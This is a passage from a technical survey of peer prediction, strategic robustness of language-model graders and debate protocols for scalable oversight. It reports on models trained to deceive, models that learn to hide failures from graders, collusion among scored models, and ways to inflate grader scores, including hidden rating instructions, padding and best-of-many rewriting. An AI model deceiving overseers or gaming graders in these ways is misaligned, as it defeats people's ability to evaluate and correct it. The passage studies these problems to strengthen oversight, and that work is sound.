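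Scores also fell on average when Lu and colleagues replaced a review with one of a different paper or deleted every other sentence, and the same was true for Yelp restaurant reviews. Nobody tried to raise the score in any of these tests. Lu and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation to later work, such as *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), which uses GPPM as a baseline.

### Self-resolution

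*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) gives the language model a larger role. The model reads everyone's reports, chooses an outcome and sets the payments. If the true outcome later becomes known, everyone's payment decreases as the model's forecasting error increases. Otherwise, payments increase with the model's rating of how consistent the reports are.

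His example has two hidden yes-or-no facts, $X$ and $Y$, and asks whether they differ. Three people each have a hint about $X$ that is right two-thirds of the time, and three others have similar hints about $Y$. A hint about one fact alone reveals nothing about whether the two differ, so nobody has a reason to trade in a prediction market on the question. A model that reads all six reports can combine them. Taking the majority on each fact gives the right answer only 62% of the time, though Della Penna describes the combined answer as correct with high probability.

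The proof that honesty is an equilibrium rests on two assumptions. The first is that the model is a *δ-sufficient world model*, meaning the outcome it selects achieves at least $1-\delta$ of the best possible welfare. This ensures good outcomes but plays no part in the incentives. The incentives come from the second assumption, *information over-determination*, under which any misreport either increases the model's expected forecasting error or is inconsistent with the other reports in a way the model can detect with high probability. This second assumption is very nearly the conclusion itself, and it requires a lot of the model.

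The example meets this condition only if the outcome becomes known. One person's lie then reduces the majority method's accuracy from 62% to 54%, so she loses money by lying. Without a known outcome, an honest hint about $X$ agrees with each of the other two hints 56% of the time and a false one 44% of the time, so no model could reliably detect the lie. A payment for agreement would still reward honesty slightly more. But a consistency rating isn't a proper score, so errors can raise the rating of a lie and lower that of an honest report. An error of 0.06 in each direction would be enough to make lying profitable.

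Della Penna acknowledges that the conditions are very strong, since enough people must share each piece of information for the model to detect even a slight bias.

### Language models as the scored agents

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when no trustworthy judge is available. Several models, the *participants*, answer a question. Another model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$ with and without seeing another's answer $A_s$. The participant that wrote $A_s$ earns the improvement,

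$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t),$$

added up over the other participants and the experts.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior over honest answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The example of the two students who earn more by calling everything correct doesn't contradict this, because in equilibrium the expert knows how participants behave. If they always give the same answer, seeing one answer doesn't help the expert predict another, and the score is zero. An expert that still assumed honesty would give the two students 0.49 each, compared with 0.22 for honest ones. The experts in the experiments see only three earlier answers from each participant, which is little evidence for detecting collusion.

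The second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as participants and experts draw theirs from the same population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, honesty is an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$ if the number of participants $n$ and the number of experts $m$ satisfy

$$m,n\;\ge\;\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\log\!\Big(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\Big).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can change the log probability of another, $L_0$ limits how far two priors can differ on the log probability of an answer, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. Suppose the questions have four options and nobody assigns any option a probability below 1%. Then $I_0$ and $L_0$ are each about 4.6, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the theorem requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters,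 the requirement exceeds seven million even if $I_0$ and $L_0$ stay the same. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which normally gives a requirement that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$, so the true numbers may be larger.

The experiments used only a handful of models, so this theorem can't explain their results. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores, using 120,000 pairs and an expert with only 135 million parameters. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

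They also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. Direct judges did worse than chance when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The pattern also held for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

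Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer hurts a weak expert's predictions more, because a weak expert relies on what the participant tells it, while a strong one can work out the answer by itself. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorems. A tiny expert surely has a larger KL error than a bigger one, so a bound like the one for GPPM would be weaker for it. But that bound covers the total error, and the ranking of two answers depends only on how much the expert's error differs between them.

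In one exception to this pattern, an expert with 3 billion parameters preferred the deceptive answer on 56% of questions when the participants had 7 billion. Wrong answers can also score higher than correct ones. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge with 7 billion. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert on a small set of questions with known answers. This seems sensible, but it assumes that an expert chosen this way will also work on questions nobody can check.

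Collusion is another problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

The reward can remove the shared benefit of colluding. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains models with a version of the Bayesian Truth Serum in which the rewards within each group of responses sum to zero. A group of responses that all contain the same lie therefore earns the same average reward as an honest group, so the group's total reward provides no incentive to become honest either.

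### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a rule that pays nothing for constant answers and needs no model to make forecasts. One language model answers questions, and several others, the *discriminators*, label each answer correct or incorrect. For every pair of discriminators, the system counts how often they gave each combination of labels and arranges the four counts in a matrix $M$. It does this separately for two halves of the tasks and pays

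$$\det(M_1)\cdot\det(M_2),$$

where the determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If one discriminator calls everything correct, both determinants are zero.

If a discriminator misreports its judgements at random, with false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$, each expected determinant is multiplied by $1-a-b$. This factor is the discrimination index $J$, measured against the discriminator's judgements rather than the truth. The expected payment is therefore proportional to $J^2$, and misreporting never raises it. A discriminator that reverses every label has $J=-1$ and receives the same expected payment as one that reports truthfully.

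Chen and colleagues state that honesty is a dominant strategy "under mild assumptions", which their appendix spells out:

- The tasks are independent draws from one distribution.
- Each discriminator applies the same reporting strategy to every task, and that strategy depends only on its private judgement of whether the answer is correct.
- Given the truth, the discriminators' judgements are independent.

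The stated reason for assuming independence is that the discriminators run separately, but separate models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) compared labels from different language models on four datasets. The labels still shared information after conditioning on a second sample from one of the models. Some of that information may reflect shared knowledge rather than shared error, so this isn't a direct test of the assumption. Shared errors wouldn't make a discriminator misreport its judgement, but discriminators would be rewarded for making the same mistakes.

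The assumption about strategies matters more for incentives. A language model reads the whole answer, so its label can depend on anything in the text. Suppose half the answers are long and every discriminator labels the long ones correct. The table compares this shortcut with other strategies, assuming that half of all answers are correct and that two agents each judge correctly 90% of the time. The first two columns use the log-score improvement, the first with an expert that always assumes honesty and the second with one that is given the agents' strategies. The last column is the expected determinant payment, up to a constant.

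| What both agents do | Expert assumes honesty | Expert knows the strategies | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| Always answer "correct" | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse every judgement | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| Label by length | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.063 |

Labelling by length scores higher than honest labelling under all three rules, because length is easy to see and the agents agree on it perfectly. The determinant theorem and Qiu and colleagues' first theorem both assume that an agent's report depends only on its private judgement, so neither rules this out. Human graders can face the same temptation. Lu and colleagues cite work on peer grading in which graders prefer an equilibrium where everyone relies on the same low-effort shortcut. Conditioning on the shortcut, as the synopsis variant does with the abstract, removes the benefit if the designer knows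 what the shortcut is.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators converge to honesty as they update their strategies. The proof assumes that each discriminator's expected payment is concave in its policy near the honest one, but under this rule it is convex. The expected determinant is proportional to the covariance between two discriminators' labels, which is linear in either one's policy, and the expected payment is proportional to the square of that covariance. Updates therefore strengthen whatever correlation a discriminator starts with. It moves towards closer agreement with its peers if its labels already tend to match theirs, and towards consistent disagreement if its labels tend to be the reverse.

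In the experiments, three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each played the game and decided the answer by majority vote. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the vote was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the best single model beforehand. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 62.7%. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA, the vote was right only 22.5% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. No baseline rewarded three discriminators simply for agreeing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the determinant rule.

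### Whether models respond to the score

All these theorems assume that agents hold beliefs and choose reports to maximise their expected score. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether the probabilities that language models state can explain their decisions. They gave four models patient descriptions from four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

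If a stated probability captures everything the model has inferred about the patient, the model's decision should add no information about whether the patient has the condition. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision did add information, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions mostly moved in the expected direction as stated probabilities rose, with one clear violation by Llama.

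Yamin and colleagues then told the models that squared error would determine their score. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers by about as much as they did when asked the same question again, whereas Llama changed its answers much more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 may already have been reporting as accurately as they could, or they may have ignored the announced score. Either way, a designer can't assume that describing a proper scoring rule in the prompt gives a model a reason to follow it.

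Training on the score doesn't require the model to care about an announcement, because the updates favour whatever scored higher. When Qiu and colleagues score models that were never trained on peer prediction, however, nothing in the set-up gives those models a reason to be honest. The score then works as a lie detector, and its reliability has to be established by experiments rather than theorems. Better results on Yamin and colleagues' tests wouldn't establish honesty either, because they point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

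## Language-model graders when the graded text is rewritten to score higher

Developers usually choose an automatic grader by how closely its scores follow human ratings, but that isn't enough when writers try to raise their scores. If careful reviewers tend to write longer reviews, a grader that only counts words will agree fairly well with human ratings, yet anyone can raise their score by padding. Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish *statistical alignment*, which is agreement with human ratings on ordinary texts, from *strategic alignment*. A grader is strategically aligned if removing relevant content from a text lowers its score, and rewriting the text without adding relevant content doesn't raise it.

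### Degrading and manipulating texts

Xu and colleagues use seven datasets. Three contain reviews (one from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference and two from university courses), two contain summaries, and two contain answers to questions, including medical ones. Each grader compares a text with a reference for the same task, such as another reviewer's report. Four of the datasets also include a human rating of each text.

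They degrade texts in six ways:

- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps
- compressing the text to roughly a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict
- swapping it for a text about a different task
- having a model write a new text from little more than an abstract, a news lead or the question

In the degradation tests, a grader passes if its average score falls significantly. The manipulations rephrase the text, add empty filler, or make the tone more positive, negative, hedged or extreme, and a grader passes if its average score does not rise significantly. Some edits don't suit some datasets, so there are 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests.

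### Why shared information is hard to inflate

Two reviews of the same paper share information because both reviewers read it. In the earlier example, two students who each judge base cases correctly 90% of the time write reports that share 0.22 nats of information. If one of them reverses a random tenth of her verdicts before submitting, the shared information drops to 0.14 nats. She can't raise it above 0.22 by rewriting her report unless she goes back to the homework or sees her classmate's review.

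The general result is the *data-processing inequality*. If someone turns a text $X$ into $X'$ without any further access to the task or to the reference $Y$, then

$$I(X';Y)\;\le\;I(X;Y).$$

It holds for mutual information in nats and for several related measures. One of these uses the total variation distance between matched and mismatched pairs:

$$I_{\mathrm{TV}}(X;Y)=\frac12\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|.$$

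$I_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the highest discrimination index $J$ that any yes-or-no test can reach when judging whether a review and a reference are about the same homework (*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, 2025). For the two students, the best test answers yes when their verdicts agree, which happens for 82% of matched pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, so $J = 0.82 - 0.50 = 0.32$.

Under the same interpretation, the inequality holds because someone with the original review could rewrite it herself and then apply whatever test works best on the rewritten version. The original therefore can't be harder to match than the rewritten text.

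A grader can only estimate shared information. Suppose its expected score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for the original texts and for every way of rewriting them. Then the argument behind the $2\varepsilon$ bound still works with the data-processing inequality in place of properness, so no rewriting can raise the expected score by more than $2\varepsilon$.

Xu and colleagues stress that this is a strong condition, because the estimate must be accurate on manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones. For example, a grader could ask a model how many times more likely the reference becomes given the review, on a scale from 1/8 to 8, and take the logarithm. Even if this works well on every ordinary review, a text containing only a hidden instruction to give the top rating could score $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ while sharing no information with the reference.

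### Three ways to estimate it

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, use a language model's token probabilities. Their score, GEM, is

$$\log Q(y\mid x)-\log Q(y),$$

which is the GPPM score minus the log probability of the reference on its own. A reviewer can't influence the subtracted term, so it doesn't change what she should write. It does make scores comparable between references that are easy and hard to predict. As in GPPM, a model first rewrites both texts in a standard style.

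TVD-MI, which Robertson and Koyejo propose in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, needs only yes-or-no outputs from a language model. The model classifies whether the text and its reference come from the same source, then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task. The text scores 1 if the model outputs yes only for the matched reference, −1 if only for the unrelated one, and 0 otherwise. The average score over many tasks is the model's $J$.

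To compute their new statement-level score, Xu and colleagues split each reference into claims and ask the model whether the text supports each one. The score is the share of the matched reference's claims that the text supports minus the share it supports from unrelated references. A review that supports five of the eight claims in its own reference and 10% of the claims in unrelated ones scores $0.625-0.10=0.525$. Adding "the writing could be clearer" to every review would raise both shares about equally, so the scores would barely change.

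The subtraction also neutralises a hidden instruction to always answer yes, because the text then scores $1-1=0$. More generally, TVD-MI and the statement-level score need a weaker condition than the $2\varepsilon$ one. Whatever mistakes the model makes on a rewritten text, its $J$ can't exceed the best achievable $J$, which can't exceed the information in the original. A rewriting can therefore gain at most the amount by which the model underestimates the information in the original texts. This follows from an inequality in Xu and colleagues' appendix, although they state only the general bound.

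GEM has the same property as GPPM, for the same reason. The proposition in the 2024 paper requires accuracy only on the more informative candidate's texts. The printed version of the proposition swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, and a small divergence in that direction would not be enough.

A model can still greatly underestimate $I_{\mathrm{TV}}$ for the original reviews. Two detailed reviews of the same paper nearly always identify the paper, so the true $I_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is close to 1. If the model's estimate is only 0.5 for the originals, rewriting them to be easier to match could raise the score by up to 0.5.

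Robertson and Koyejo prefer total variation partly because it is easier to certify from data. They prove that a method which assumes nothing about the distribution can't reliably certify more than $\ln(2kN^2)$ nats of mutual information from $N$ pairs, where $1/k$ is an allowance for unlucky samples. With 100 pairs and $k=20$, the limit is about 13 nats, and each additional nat requires 65% more pairs. For total variation, the limit is $1-1/(2kN^2)$, which is almost the maximum. GEM avoids the limit only by relying on the language model's probabilities.

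### What the tests found

In Xu and colleagues' tests, TVD-MI and the statement-level score use Claude Haiku 4.5, and GEM uses the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The direct graders read the text and its reference, then give a score. The correlations below are averages over the four datasets that have human ratings.

| Grader | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
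|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, direct | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Statement-level score | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

The direct graders agree best with people and are the easiest to manipulate. Rephrasing the ICLR reviews raised the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them by 0.25 standard deviations. On long answers to general questions, hedging the claims more raised Claude Haiku 4.5's scores by 0.48, and making them more extreme raised its scores by 0.40. Since opposite changes both raised scores, the increases probably came from the rewriting model's prose.

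Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when it graded text directly and none when used inside either information-based score. Xu and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the design of the score rather than from the model. This is a good comparison, but a noisy score can easily pass such tests because any rise is less likely to be statistically significant, and a grader that scored at random would pass nearly all of them.

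This may partly explain TVD-MI's clean record. It missed 15 degradations, and its scores for medical answers rose by 0.34 standard deviations when the answers were compressed to roughly a tenth of their length. In Robertson and Koyejo's own tests, it barely distinguished pairs of faithful peer reviews from pairs with one problematic review, scoring 0.54 where guessing would score 0.5.

The statement-level score has a more convincing record, because it detected 34 of the 37 degradations and is less noisy. For rephrased reviews in one of the courses, the 95% interval for its change was ±0.07 standard deviations, compared with ±0.16 for TVD-MI. Although the score is robust, it correlates with human ratings much less than any direct grader does.

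All three of its misses involved texts that a model had written from only a news lead or a question. The direct graders often preferred these texts to the originals, and Sonnet's scores for medical answers rose by 1.18 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, but an answer that Claude Haiku 4.5 writes from the question alone could be better than the one it replaces, so a higher score isn't clearly a mistake.

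The case is clearer for peer reviews written from the abstract alone. In Xu and colleagues' 2024 tests, replacing human reviews with these raised a GPT-4o grader's scores by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered GEM's by 0.19.

GEM also passed the 2024 rephrasing tests, but in 2026 rephrasing raised its scores on ICLR reviews by 0.07 standard deviations. The newer prompt let the model reorganise the review, and Xu and colleagues think this made the review easier to match with the reference. The theory allows this kind of gain when a model underestimates the original review.

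### What a fixed set of edits leaves open

These tests apply each edit once per text and average the results, but an agent can try many versions and keep the best. If rewording changes a score at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 versions scores about 0.25 higher than the average one. An agent that sees the scores and keeps the highest-scoring version has also used the reference indirectly, so the data-processing inequality no longer protects the grader. Training against a grader works similarly. Xu and colleagues recommend testing with an adversary that searches for edits that raise the score, but they have not run such tests.

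The inequality also doesn't cover an agent that goes back to the source. Robertson and Koyejo describe but did not test a writer who includes as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, to overlap with whatever the reference contains.

The 2024 GEM paper gives some evidence that such overlap raises scores. Several large models outscored human reviewers, even after GEM discounted information in the abstract. Human reviewers scored highest only when GEM also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models had repeated these points, which human reviewers tend to leave out.

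The statement-level score seems especially open to this tactic because it measures whether the reference's claims appear in the review and deducts almost nothing for extra ones. A reviewer could list fifty possible flaws of a particular paper and get credit for the few that another reviewer also found.

Shared information can also be useless. Robertson and Koyejo made four surface changes to summaries, two of which inserted short codes derived from the context. TVD-MI's average score rose each time, by 0.03 to 0.11, although the smallest rise was within sampling error. Its ability to separate faithful from problematic summaries fell from 0.77 to 0.71 at worst, while that of a direct grader using the same model and a reference fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The 2024 paper warns that, similarly, if every reviewer submits text from one language model, GEM may give that model the highest score.

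### Statistical guarantees for direct graders

Three papers from 2026 keep the direct grader and try to limit its errors statistically.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit how far irrelevant changes to a text can move a grader's scores. They take a fixed batch of texts, make random changes of a chosen kind, such as reformatting, and measure the typical shift in the scores. They then shrink the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that a random change of the same kind moves the final scores by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. For $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the root-mean-square shift before adding noise must be below 0.035. On a benchmark of 500 chatbot questions, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

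This guarantee comes entirely from the shrinkage, because the theorem holds for any amount of noise, however small, up to a maximum. Shrinking the scores would give the same guarantee for a useless grader. It also leaves their order unchanged, so a text that has overtaken a better one by manipulation stays ahead unless the noise reverses them.

Feuer and colleagues say that their guarantee is not worst-case. It covers an unforeseen exploit only if the exploit's typical effect is no larger than the effects they measured. They compare it with an earlier method, *Trust or Escalate*, which guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with human raters, but only on cases where the grader doesn't abstain.

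*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects systematic errors in graders that choose between two answers. For example, a grader might give the longer answer an 80% chance of being preferred in cases where people prefer it only 65% of the time. The method uses human preferences to learn corrections for many groups of comparisons at once, which is called *multicalibration*. The developer doesn't have to name a group if its pattern of errors shows up in a numerical representation of the answers. Across five datasets, the corrections raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

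The guarantee limits the average error within a group and weakens as the group gets rarer. For a named group that makes up a share $p$ of comparisons and falls within one range of confidence, the theorem bounds the bias by $\alpha/(2\sqrt p)$, where $\alpha$ is the calibration tolerance. With $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is one percentage point for a group that makes up a quarter of the comparisons and 50 points for one that makes up 1 in 10,000. A new exploit is likely to be at least that rare in the calibration data. Once agents start using it, the mix of texts changes, and the guarantee no longer applies until the developer collects new human labels.

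*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model fails, rather than scoring individual texts. People label a small sample of the model's outputs, and a language-model grader labels a much larger one. The human labels give plausible ranges for the grader's true and false positive rates, and the method finds the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. The method lowered the estimate's mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% in a version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence. The theory covers fixed values for the two rates rather than the ranges used in practice. If those values are wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the grader labels. When 5% of outputs are failures, a small error in the false positive rate affects the estimate 19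 times as much as an equal error in the true positive rate.

This method can handle outputs that exploit the grader, provided the human-labelled sample comes from the same model and contains the same exploits. It fails if the model changes afterwards. Suppose the grader flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable outputs, and the model fails 5% of the time. The grader then flags 9.25% of outputs, and correcting for its errors gives the true failure rate of 5%. If further training teaches the model to hide failures so that the grader flags only half of them, the grader flags 7.25% of outputs. Correcting with the old error rates then gives an estimate of 2.6%, although the true failure rate is still 5%.

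## Debate theory when the judge makes mistakes

All the graders described so far read the whole text they scored. This is impossible when the work is too long or difficult to check in full. In a *debate*, two models argue about a claim until they disagree about a single step, and a judge checks only that step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people can't answer themselves. The debater who convinces the judge earns the reward, so a theorem has to show that the honest debater can win.

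### Judging a long argument by one step

Suppose a model called Alice has searched the literature on caffeine and learning. She claims that 412 of the 1,024 studies she found have no clear flaws, and a second model, Bob, disputes the number. Alice states how many of the 412 are in the first 512 studies, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one study is left for the judge to read. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong in each round, so Bob can follow the mistake down to a single study. If her total is right, she can answer truthfully throughout, and her claim about the last study will be correct.

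*AI safety via debate* proves that, with perfect play, debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One example is counting the primes below a very large number. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one might need an impractically long search to win.

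In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that the honest debater can win with little more computation than the task itself takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. The honest side always wins, and the judge answers only one question however long the argument is.

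The ideal component here is the judge's opinion. Under the theorem, a claim is true if the judge would accept it after checking every step himself, so his mistakes become part of the definition of truth. If he wrongly considers every industry-funded study flawed, the theorem still holds, but the debate settles on the total that leaves those studies out. Alice loses if she reports the real total, because Bob can send any sound industry-funded study to the judge, who will reject it.

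As with graders, errors that always fall on the same inputs do more harm than random ones. If the judge errs at random on 5% of steps, an honest debater loses at most 5% of debates, however long the argument is. But if the judge always gets the same 5% of studies wrong, Bob can defeat a correct total by pointing to any of those 51 studies. When the judge errs on a limited set of questions, debate can't verify every argument, because one misjudged step can reverse a conclusion that needs every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which arguments it can still verify.

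### When the judge's answers vary

People disagree about whether a study is flawed, and a language model may answer differently each time. In the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge therefore says yes to each question with some fixed probability. The result of Alice's whole plan is then random too, and the debate has to establish whether the plan would end in a yes more than two-thirds of the time or less than one-third. Each step of the plan works as follows:

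1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that the judge would say yes, given the answers so far.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the fractional part. The answer is yes if the result is at most $\hat p$.
3. Bob either accepts $\hat p$ and lets the debate continue, or disputes it. A dispute ends the debate. The judge answers the question many times, and Alice wins only if the share of yes answers is close to $\hat p$.

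If Bob never disputes anything, the answer to the last step is the verdict. The random numbers stop either debater from choosing convenient answers.

Small errors in $\hat p$ could still add up over a long plan. The theorem therefore assumes that the plan is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that for every input $x$ and every other judge $O'$,

$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| \;<\; K\,\sup_z\big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|,$$

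where $M^O$ is the plan carried out with the judge $O$. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by less than $K$ points.

In a dispute, the protocol sets $d=150K$ and takes $192d^2\ln 100$ samples, which is about 19.9 million judgements for $K=1$. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5. Running 65 debates and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 95%, but could require 1.3 billion judgements.

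Carrying out the plan directly takes at most one judgement per step, so with these constants the protocol saves the judge work only if the plan has more than about 20 million steps. The constants are loose, since a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that a sixth as many samples would be enough. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a version checked by the proof assistant Lean, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise anyone who is unsure to trust the constants in that version.

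Their proof also implies a limit on how much bias a debate can tolerate. Suppose the judge's probability of saying yes is within $\varepsilon$ of an ideal judge's on every question, and the honest debater can predict the real judge. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least $3/5-K\varepsilon$, which is better than even as long as $K\varepsilon$ is below 1/10. Three simple plans show how much depends on $K$:

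| Plan | $K$ | Samples per dispute | Bias tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question and return the answer | 1 | 20 million | 10 points |
| Majority of 99 answers, each yes with probability 90% | 2 | 80 million | 5 points |
| All 99 answers must be yes, each with probability 99.9% | 94 | 180 billion | 0.1 points |

The bias here is a uniform error, so a single question that the judge always gets wrong is enough to void the guarantee.

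### Whether language models meet the condition

Sampling a language-model judge twenty million times would show precisely how it tends to answer, but not whether its answers are right. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) describes the errors of such systems as varying by query, correlated across calls and hard to bound uniformly, so repeating a query may not reduce them. The paper treats a uniform error bound over all queries as an aspirational target.

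The Lipschitz constant $K$ depends on the argument as well as the judge. An argument built from independent pieces of evidence resembles the majority vote in the table, and one in which every step must be right resembles the last row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that $K$ is at most on the order of the number of steps, but the protocol stops saving any work once $K$ reaches about the square root of that number. They don't estimate $K$ for a real task.

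At $K=1$, the proof also requires an honest Alice to predict the judge to within 1/1,200 at every step. If she says that 75% of raters would call a study flawed and the true figure is 76%, Bob can dispute it and win. Setting $d=10$ instead would allow her an error of slightly more than one percentage point and require only 88,000 samples, but the same proof would then guarantee an honest Alice a win in only 54% of debates, and an honest Bob in only 51%.

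### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person could judge may be far too long to write, even if the model's computation was short. Alice can avoid writing it all out by repeatedly splitting the argument into parts, but then Bob has to know which part is wrong.

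*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which neither debater can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false. To identify it, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. If he guesses in each of about 300 rounds, his chance of reaching the factor is around 1 in $10^{300}$.

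The judge makes no mistakes in this example and could easily check any single division. Bob is the component that falls short of the theorem's assumptions. The judge also can't reject every argument in which Bob can't find a flaw, because Alice would argue exactly the same way about a number that really was prime.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol in which Bob only has to give sensible probabilities and doesn't need to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected a faulty definition of stability that the first version of the main theorem relied on.

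Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small initial reward that is larger on average when Bob's estimate favours her answer. In each of $d$ rounds, she says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true. If this distribution implies a different probability for the claim she split, Alice earns the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. She then picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimate.

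For example, suppose Bob gives a 70% chance that most studies find a benefit from caffeine. Alice says this is too low and lists the studies. Bob's estimates for the individual studies imply 80%, so Alice earns 0.1 times the round's weight.

With the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely. Each subclaim that a range contains no factor then has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice picks a range, but she can't tell whether 90% is too high or too low for that range, so on average she gains nothing.

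An honest Alice can win because a dishonest Bob eventually contradicts either himself or the judge. Each round has $\rho$ times the weight of the one before, so her reward for catching him late outweighs her earlier losses. This requires her argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if every subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Otherwise, Bob could spread a large error over many subclaims until the error in each was too small to matter.

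A majority vote in which two-thirds of many studies agree has $\rho=4$, because overturning it means reversing a quarter of the agreeing studies. If all $q$ subclaims must be true, as in a mathematical proof, $\rho=q$. Alice can lose with a correct argument of this kind, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker. The protocol doesn't need stability to stop false claims.

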